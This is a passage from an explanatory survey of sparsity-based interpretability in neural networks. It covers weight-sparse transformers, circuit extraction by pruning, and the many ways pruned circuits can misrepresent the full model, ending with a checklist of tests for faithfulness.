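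Workers saw pictures representing five of the features behind one class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. They then chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, while random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The features were the same in both models, so the workers did better because the decision depended on fewer of them. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten highest-weighted features for each class, the sparse layer reached 69.78% accuracy and the dense one 58.46%. When they removed those ten instead, the sparse layer fell to 10.84% and the dense one only to 55.22%. Someone who knows a dense layer's main features therefore knows little about its decisions.

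A sparse final layer also helped find a fault in a language model that flags abusive comments. Developers had retrained the model to stop treating words for religions and other identities as signs of abuse. The features in the sparse layer suggested that the model now treated them as signs of harmlessness. Adding "christianity" to an abusive sentence lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, just below the flagging threshold.

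This is good evidence that sparsity can help people predict what a network will do, but only the last layer was sparse. Tracing how the network computes its features from the pixels was as hard as before.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues instead prune the network separately for each photograph. They make altered copies of the photograph and record every layer's inputs X and outputs Y. For each layer, they look for sparse weights W that make ‖WX − Y‖² as small as possible. This keeps the connections that matter for that photograph and drops the others, including those that make a polysemantic neuron respond to other things.

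In the human study, 24 volunteers made 746 judgements. For each one, a volunteer saw an artificial image designed to activate the neuron for an unnamed class, and had to say which of two marked regions in a photograph activated that neuron. The answer key was computed from the unpruned network. Volunteers agreed with it 69.8% of the time when the artificial image came from the pruned network and 56.7% when it came from the unpruned one. Much of this gain arose because volunteers were undecided less often. When they did choose a region, agreement rose from 73.6% to 79.9%.

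Pruning a network for a single photograph can separate the meanings of one neuron. The network had mistaken two photographs for cigarette lighters, and the usual image for the "lighter" neuron didn't explain why. After pruning for each photograph, the neuron's image showed match heads for the first and flames for the second. But each mask applies to only one photograph, so the method gives many partial views of the network rather than one small network to trace.

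### Training a language model to be sparse

The best case for sparsity comes from models that have few connections from early in training, before concepts come to share neurons. Gao and colleagues trained such models in 2025 and presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

Their models are transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and predicts the next one. Each token has a list of numbers, called channels, that every layer can read and add to. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The layers between them process each token separately, using hidden neurons like those described earlier.

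Training repeats three steps:

1. Update every weight in the usual way, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each table of weights, keep a fixed share with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Lower that share slightly, until it reaches its target about halfway through training.

A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough, unlike in ordinary pruning, so the model can change which connections it uses as it learns. Adding neurons does not increase the number of nonzero weights, so the model has room to give concepts their own neurons. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also mildly limit activations, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

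A table of how likely each token is to follow every other token stays dense, with 2,048 × 2,048 entries, or about 4.2 million. The researchers added it so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to store common pairs, and they argue that such a table is simple to understand.

The models learned from Python code, and each of the 20 test tasks requires choosing between two ways to continue a program. For example, one task involves matching quotation marks, and another involves tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to a set with ".add" and to a string with "+=".

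### How the circuits were counted

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues give every node an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one of the shared channels. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training text. As with folding a constant into a bias, this removes the information that the node carries but keeps its usual contribution. They then train the switches to minimise

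task loss + c × number of nodes left on,

where c sets the price of a node. The final circuit is the smallest they can find with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Its size is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. They average sizes over the tasks using the geometric mean, so one huge circuit doesn't dominate. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 connections, it is 100, whereas the ordinary mean is 505.

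Researchers used the same method to prune a sparse model and a dense one that predicted Python code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

Part of that difference comes from how Gao and colleagues count connections. Their method removes nodes and keeps every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes. If ten channels feed ten neurons in a dense model, all 100 connections count, even those that hardly matter. In a sparse model, most of the 100 are zero. Pruning individual connections in both models would be a fairer comparison, and Gao and colleagues say they would ideally do this. The smaller count still reflects a real difference in how hard the circuits are to trace, since a reader of the dense circuit has to check each of its 100 connections before treating it as negligible.

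### Closing a quotation mark

The nine-connection circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and works in two stages.

In an early layer, two neurons respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it distinguishes the two types of mark.

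A later attention layer carries the type to the end of the string. Attention gives each earlier token a share of influence that depends on a "query" number q from the current token and a "key" number k from the earlier one:

share of a token = exp(q × k) / sum of exp(q × k) over all tokens.

The layer then multiplies each token's value by its share and adds up the results. In this circuit, the key (k) is the output of the first neuron, the value is the output of the second, and the query (q) is nearly constant. For example, if q is 1 and k is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, the opening mark's share is 148/157, or about 94%. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the layer passes on about +0.94 or −0.94, and the model chooses the matching mark.

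This circuit is interpretable in all three senses, at least for this task. A person can trace it, its two neurons have recognisable meanings, and a person can use it to predict the model's answer. Switching off only the circuits' nodes severely damages performance on the tasks, but there is also evidence that circuits found this way can misrepresent the model.

### Predicting mistakes

A better test of understanding is whether it helps us find mistakes that nobody has seen yet. In another task, the model has to close a simple list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Gao and colleagues found that the model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold.

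For a fixed number of open brackets, the average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 give only 0.05, so a long nested list can produce a smaller value than a short simple one. The researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did, even without pruning. They also got it to close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on the long lists.

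Gao and colleagues spent about a day examining each of three circuits in detail. They chose these circuits because they looked simple. For the bracket circuit, they removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

The components in a circuit also have connections that the task doesn't use. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses nine. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. The researchers think someone could trace the quotation-mark circuit without knowing the task in advance, but probably not the bracket circuit.

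Some neurons in these models still serve several concepts, especially in circuits for harder tasks. How easy a circuit is to describe also depends on its nodes as well as its number of connections, because a node that acts like a switch is simpler to explain than one whose exact strength matters. Gao and colleagues tested how switch-like the nodes were by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. For a model of a given total size, this generally harmed performance less when more of the weights were nonzero, although allowing more nonzero weights makes circuits larger. The results were noisy, but they suggest that the sparsest model isn't the simplest in every respect.

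### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuits cover only the tasks that researchers choose. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead sampled nonzero weights from every layer of hidden neurons and looked for a short description of when each one matters. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those places with a condition such as "the current token is a number".

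They then put the weight back only where the condition held. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it only at numbers reduces that increase to 0.0001. The condition accounts for 75% of the weight's effect, which is just enough to pass. Restoring the weight everywhere except at numbers must recover no more than 25% of the effect, and the condition may hold for at most half of the text. The description must also hold up reliably on ten new stretches of text.

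| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python, from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same design, so they give the cleanest comparison. In the Python model, one neuron that responds to numbers had nine nonzero incoming weights. According to their descriptions, separate weights handled numbers of one, two and three digits.

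Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower limit, because the conditions could refer to nearby tokens but not to meaning or anything that required tracking earlier text. The descriptions also explain less than a circuit does, since they specify when a weight matters but not what it computes.

### The cost of sparsity

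Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting code. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrank the circuits and improved the predictions. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability.

Better software could reduce that inefficiency but not eliminate it, because ordinary chips process scattered weights poorly, just as they do in unstructured pruning. On one widely used graphics chip, the circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the circuits that do everything else. Gao and colleagues therefore think that models of this kind will probably never match the most capable dense ones.

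OpenAI's researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in the small models.

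## Whether a pruned circuit shows how the original network works

Gao and colleagues' nine-connection circuit still outputs the right quotation mark when they switch off the rest of the model. This shows that those nine connections are enough to do the task, but not that the full model does it the same way.

Removing part of a network changes what the remaining parts receive. A neuron that used to add up 40 numbers may now add up three, so it may respond to different things. Searching for a small circuit makes this worse, because the search favors any shortcut that pruning makes possible, even one that the full network doesn't use.

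A pruned circuit can perfectly perform a task that the full network always gets wrong. In the earlier example of cancelling paths, the network computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is zero for every x. Suppose someone searches it for a circuit that outputs x whenever x is positive. Removing the second neuron leaves y = ReLU(x), which does exactly that. Both remaining connections count as working under the path test, and their weights are unchanged.

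### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what changes. Zero ablation sets a node's output to zero, while mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues use, sets it to the node's average output over a reference set of inputs.

Suppose a neuron outputs 4 for half of all inputs and 6 for the rest, and the next neuron computes ReLU(h − 3), where h is the first neuron's output. The next neuron then outputs either 1 or 3. Mean ablation keeps the first neuron's average contribution by setting h to 5, so the next neuron outputs 2. Zero ablation removes that contribution by setting h to 0, so the next neuron outputs 0, which it never does in the full network.

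Mean ablation can also create unnatural conditions. If a node outputs 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the rest, mean ablation sets it to 5, which it never outputs. Some researchers instead use the node's value on a different input, which is at least a value the node really takes.

The choice affects how faithful a circuit appears. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) lists six ways ablation experiments differ and tests three published circuits under different set-ups. The faithfulness scores depended heavily on these details, so a score means little unless researchers say exactly what they removed and what they replaced it with.

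### A circuit for a nonsense task

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) replicated Gao and colleagues' main results and then tested whether the circuits were faithful. The models had two layers and were trained on simple stories. In the three sparse models, between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero.

Drori compared the circuits of sparse models and a dense model on three tasks. In the first, the model is given a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach" and must continue with "he" or "she". In the second, it is given "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" and must choose between "him" and "her". In the third, it must end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and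 the difference was smaller.

Drori then changed the first task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had never learned this pattern, which no story follows. Yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word a probability of about 95%. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar score.

The nonsense circuit is three times as large, so circuit size carries some information about what the model has learned. But 30 nodes is still small, and someone who saw only the circuit's size and score might think it described a real ability. The search could build this circuit because the model already distinguishes male from female names, and the mask only had to connect that distinction to different words.

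Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, ran a similar test on a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic design as a language model. Zhang searched for circuits that would give the score for one class to photographs of an unrelated class. The circuits did this correctly for 92.9% of new images, using 19% of the model's nodes. When Zhang labelled the images at random, so there was no rule to find, the circuits scored 52.5%, close to guessing. The search can therefore find a circuit that follows a rule the model doesn't, if the model's features allow it, but it can't find a circuit for every possible set of answers.

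### Nodes that change jobs

Drori also compared the internal workings of the full and pruned models. In the first pronoun task, one attention head in the full model gives most of its weight to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes for this head, so the head weights every token equally. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

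In a prompt of seven tokens, each token's share of the attention is 1/7. If the value is +1 at a female name and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about 0.14, a weak signal that still favors the right pronoun. Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the original model averages over the whole phrase, and miss the step in which it picks out the name.

Individual nodes changed too. One responded negatively to female names in the pruned model but positively to male names in the full one. Another detected the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but in the full model its output at the end of the prompt did not depend on the first name. A third distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

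The circuit for the first pronoun task also contained sources, which contributed only constants. Tracing paths would have identified the sources but not the nodes whose roles had changed, because those nodes were still on paths from input to output.

Gao and colleagues' tests of their circuits would not detect a node whose function changes when the network is pruned. Keeping only the circuit shows what the node does after pruning. When they instead remove only the circuit from the full model, the result shows that the node matters there, but not why.

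Ordinary pruning, done without searching for a circuit, can also change what a component does. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned the language model GPT-2 and examined a well-studied circuit of 26 attention heads. The circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to" with the other person's name. In one experiment, Faumi used a magnitude rule to remove 30% of the neurons between the attention layers and left all 26 heads in place. The heads that normally promote the right name now suppressed it, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time.

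Perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts text, didn't reveal the damage. It was 74.6 for this model and 140.1 for one that had lost attention heads at random, which suggests this model was less damaged. A mask can therefore keep every component of a known circuit while changing what the circuit does.

### Rules that agree on the training prompts

Drori's second pronoun task shows another way a pruned circuit can get the right answers for the wrong reason. The search used only prompts with one male and one female name, so matching the pronoun to the first name gives the same correct answer as choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

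| First name | Second name | Right pronoun | Rule based on the first name | Rule based on the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it must have relied mostly on the first name.

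Drori ran the search 100 times, changing only the random starting mask and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the names had the same gender, so they were using the second rule. They matched the model on every kind of prompt used in the search but contradicted it on same-gender prompts, which the search had not included.

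The search also found different rules on different runs, so a researcher who ran it once could have reported either rule as the model's method, depending on the random seed.

### How layer normalisation hides missing parts

Layer normalisation gives a search another shortcut. It divides a list of numbers by their typical size, so later layers receive numbers on a similar scale. If pruning makes all the numbers smaller, layer normalisation enlarges whatever is left.

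Suppose two channels hold the values 1 and 10 just before the final layer, and the first supports the right answer. Leaving out the step that subtracts the average, layer normalisation divides both by their root mean square:

√((1² + 10²) / 2) ≈ 7.1

The first channel becomes 1/7.1, or about 0.14. If pruning removes most of the nodes that write to these channels and leaves 0.1 in each, their root mean square is 0.1, so the first channel becomes 0.1/0.1 = 1. After normalization, the evidence for the right answer is about seven times as strong as in the full model, even though pruning removed nine tenths of it before normalization.

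Drori checked this by recording the divisors in the full model and reusing them in the pruned model. In the example, the first channel would then be 0.1/7.1, or about 0.014. With the divisors frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so the smaller circuits had depended on the enlargement.

Freezing solved only part of the problem. On prompts with two names of the same gender, it made circuits from a larger model more accurate but circuits from a smaller model less accurate. Drori tuned the search only once for each model and warns that luck in that tuning could have affected all 100 runs.

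Zhang found that the effect also distorts comparisons between models. Freezing the divisors lowered the accuracy of circuits by 22.6 percentage points in the unpruned vision transformer, but by only 11.3 points in one with 90% of its weights removed. Without a correction, circuits from the unpruned model lose more of their ability to match that model, and the pruned model's circuits look smaller by comparison. Searching with fully frozen divisors was unstable, and some circuits shrank to nothing. Zhang therefore used the larger of the full model's divisor and the circuit's own, which prevents enlargement.

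Zhang also trained the circuits to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and compared circuits that matched their models equally well. On average, a circuit for one class contained 15.0% of the nodes in the unpruned model and 15.6% to 15.9% of those in the pruned models. The pruned models' circuits had far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. For this kind of model, pruning after training did not make the decisions simpler.

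Drori presents the language-model tests as evidence of faults in the method of extracting circuits, not in training models to be sparse. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Drori used zero ablation, because it usually gave much smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the first pronoun task. One person who replied to the post, however, reported that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits. Because the ablation methods differ, it is unknown how often Gao and colleagues' own circuits have the same faults.

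### Putting removed parts back

Another reply to Drori's post proposes a remedy for these failures and gives a general reason for them. In a large network, a search can choose which nodes to remove so that the effects of removing them cancel out. The usual test removes all of these nodes at once, so it never reveals the cancellation.

Suppose three nodes contribute 2, 3 and −3 to an output, for a total of 2. The second and third cancel, so removing both leaves the output at 2 and makes them appear unnecessary. But removing only the second changes the output to −1, and removing only the third changes it to 5.

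Let K be the set of nodes in the circuit, and let f_S(x) be the network's output for input x when only the nodes in S are on. The usual test requires

f_K(x) ≈ f(x),

while the stricter one requires

f_S(x) ≈ f(x) for every set S that contains K.

A large network has too many sets of nodes to test them all, so researchers can switch a random selection of nodes outside the circuit back on. In adversarial ablation, they instead use an optimiser to find the selection that does the most damage. An unrestricted optimiser could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in particular inputs, so the reply recommends making the optimiser use the same selection for a whole batch of inputs.

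Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey put this into practice in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026). They divided the weight tables of a small language model into about 10,000 simple pieces that add up to the originals. They then looked for the pieces that make the model continue "The princess lost" with "her", once with the usual test and once with random and adversarial ablation.

| Search | Pieces kept | Other pieces all off | Others off at random | Others off adversarially |
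|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The last three columns show the probability of "her". The full model's was 0.586, so with nothing else on, both circuits do better than the model they are supposed to explain. Adversarial ablation exposed the smaller circuit's weakness, but random ablation didn't.

The six pieces correspond closely to the two strongest pathways in the larger circuit, one that carries the fact that a princess is female and one that predicts a pronoun after "lost". They also give the right answer for "The lady lost". But they leave out the parts of the model that suppress other continuations, and parts that influence that suppression.

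A second prompt shows that an explanation can pass the usual test while leaving out something essential. The model had to close an angle bracket, and gave the right symbol a probability of 0.547. When Braun and colleagues removed a group of pieces from its second attention layer, the probability fell to 0.015. When they removed the same group from a circuit of 158 pieces, the probability stayed at about 1 under the usual test, but fell to 0.021 under adversarial ablation, much as in the full model.

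In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers said the result casts some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks. It also shows that a more faithful circuit can be harder to understand. The larger circuit has 150 pieces for one word of one short sentence, and the researchers did not try to understand all of them. Even this circuit lost some of its probability under adversarial ablation, so it is incomplete.

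A circuit that is sufficient to produce an answer can also be incomplete, because the full model may have other ways to reach the same answer. Korznikov and colleagues tested 16 circuits of 20 neurons each in their language model with sparse activations. On average, the circuits alone gave the target word almost the same probability as the full model. Removing a circuit from the model typically cut that probability to about 12% of its original value. In one comparison, removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect. For some prompts, however, the target word kept much of its probability without the circuit, because other neurons supported the same word.

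### Restoring a circuit in a damaged model

Zhang offers more encouraging evidence, testing whether a circuit from an unpruned vision transformer predicts where pruning does harm. Zhang pruned 70% of the model's weights without retraining, then restored only the pruned weights in one class's circuit. The restored weights made up about 4% of the weights in the model's main layers.

Zhang measured the damage from pruning by how much the log-probability of the right class fell. Across 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit undid 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning and 93% of the damage from Wanda, a method that also takes into account the size of each weight's input. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when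 Zhang restored the alligator circuit.

A circuit that was only a product of the search would be unlikely to do this. The test shows that these circuits contain much of what the model depends on for each class. It doesn't show how the nodes recognise an alligator, which would be hard to work out because an average circuit contains 15% of the model's nodes.

### Skills that share neurons

Even a perfect search would have trouble if a network doesn't store its skills in separate places. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tests this on an artificial task with six switches, each assigned three of 18 data bits. When one switch is on, the network has to determine whether that switch's three bits contain an odd number of ones. When the first three switches are on, it has to do this for all nine of their bits together, and likewise for the last three.

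Michaud and colleagues trained networks on both nine-bit tasks and all six smaller ones. They then tried to remove the networks' ability to do the second nine-bit task while keeping their ability to do the first. Using a score much like Mozer and Smolensky's relevance, they first pruned the hidden neurons whose removal least changed the average loss on the first task.

Accuracy on the first task fell quickly as the network was pruned, but another 1,000 steps of training on that task restored it at higher sparsities. This was too little training to learn the task from scratch, so some of the original mechanism must have survived. But part of the second task often survived too. Even when Michaud and colleagues had pruned as far as they could for the first task, a little retraining often restored some ability on the second. How entangled the tasks were depended strongly on the random seed.

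In such a network, many of the working connections that remain after pruning for one task also serve another. Explaining them all in terms of the first task would be wrong for some, even though every one lies on a path from input to output.

The tasks separated after Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the first one with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero:

penalty = λ × Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron), added up over all neurons.

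They could then prune more neurons, and retraining could not bring back the second task at any level of pruning. This is useful for building a specialised network, but the extra training changes the network, so a clean circuit found afterwards explains the new network and not necessarily the one that learned both tasks.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to specialise it in Python code. After moderate retraining, removing random parts worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. The remaining parts can therefore hardly show where the model stores its knowledge of Python. However, the researchers used a simple pruning method and did not test what the pruned model could still do outside Python.

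Retraining can also change how a network works. Zhang retrained an unpruned model in the same way as the pruned ones. On most measures of the model's neurons, its features and the pixels it relied on, retraining alone changed it at least as much as pruning to 70% did. Without such a control, researchers can easily mistake the effects of retraining for those of pruning.

### How many correct circuits a small network has

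Researchers looking for a circuit usually assume that there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks with few enough possible circuits to check them all. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They ran every possible circuit in it with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that also computed XOR perfectly.

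They then looked for ways to describe each circuit as a series of logical steps. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) outputs 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are on. It computes OR if any output above 0.5 counts as "yes", and AND if only outputs above 1.5 count. Each step has to follow from the one before, so the other neurons in the circuit rule out some of these readings, but usually many remain. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid descriptions each, or 45,543 in total.

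Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and searching the same network for places that behaved like their intermediate steps, even when the researchers changed the values there. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of descriptions found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network, so the true numbers are higher. None of the networks had exactly one description. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, so networks trained on more tasks may have fewer alternative descriptions.

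For a more realistic case, the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could check every circuit only in the network's last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 that worked. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

Many of these circuits probably differ by only a connection or two, and the test they passed was lenient. Each circuit had to give the right answers with everything else removed, a kind of test that adversarial ablation showed to be inadequate. Stricter tests might eliminate most of them. But Méloux and colleagues point out that choosing the smallest circuit would not establish which explanation is right, since one extra node doesn't make an explanation wrong. They also note that several explanations may be acceptable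 if the aim is only to predict or control the network.

Large models show a related instability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly searched for circuits in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using slightly different data or settings. These small changes often produced very different circuits. They recommend repeating every search on resampled data and reporting how much the results vary.

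### Tests for a claim about working connections

A researcher who prunes a network may claim that the remaining working connections explain how it does a task. The first test of this claim needs only the mask and the biases, but the others require running the network.

1. Trace the paths, fold constants into the biases and remove idle connections. Whatever is left is the circuit to test.
2. State what replaces each removed part, and repeat the main result with at least one alternative, such as mean ablation instead of zero ablation.
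3. Check that the circuit reproduces the full network's own answers, including its mistakes. A circuit that is more accurate than the network is doing something different.
4. Prevent layer normalisation from enlarging what remains.
5. Run the same search for a nonsense task and on a network with untrained weights, since masks alone can make such a network perform well. The real circuit should be much smaller or much more accurate than either.
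6. Compare each node's output, and each attention pattern, in the circuit and in the full network. A node that responds to different things has changed jobs.
7. Write down other rules that would give the same answers, and try inputs on which they disagree.
8. Remove the circuit from the full network, and compare the damage with that from removing random parts of the same size and type. If little changes, the network has other ways to do the task.
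9. Switch the removed parts back on in random and adversarial combinations. If the answer changes, some of those parts belong in the explanation.
10. Test the circuit's connections on other tasks before giving them a meaning based on one.
11. Repeat the search with new random seeds and resampled data, and report how far the circuits overlap and whether they follow the same rule.
12. If the network was retrained after pruning, give an unpruned copy the same retraining and compare the two. Otherwise, limit the explanation to the retrained network.
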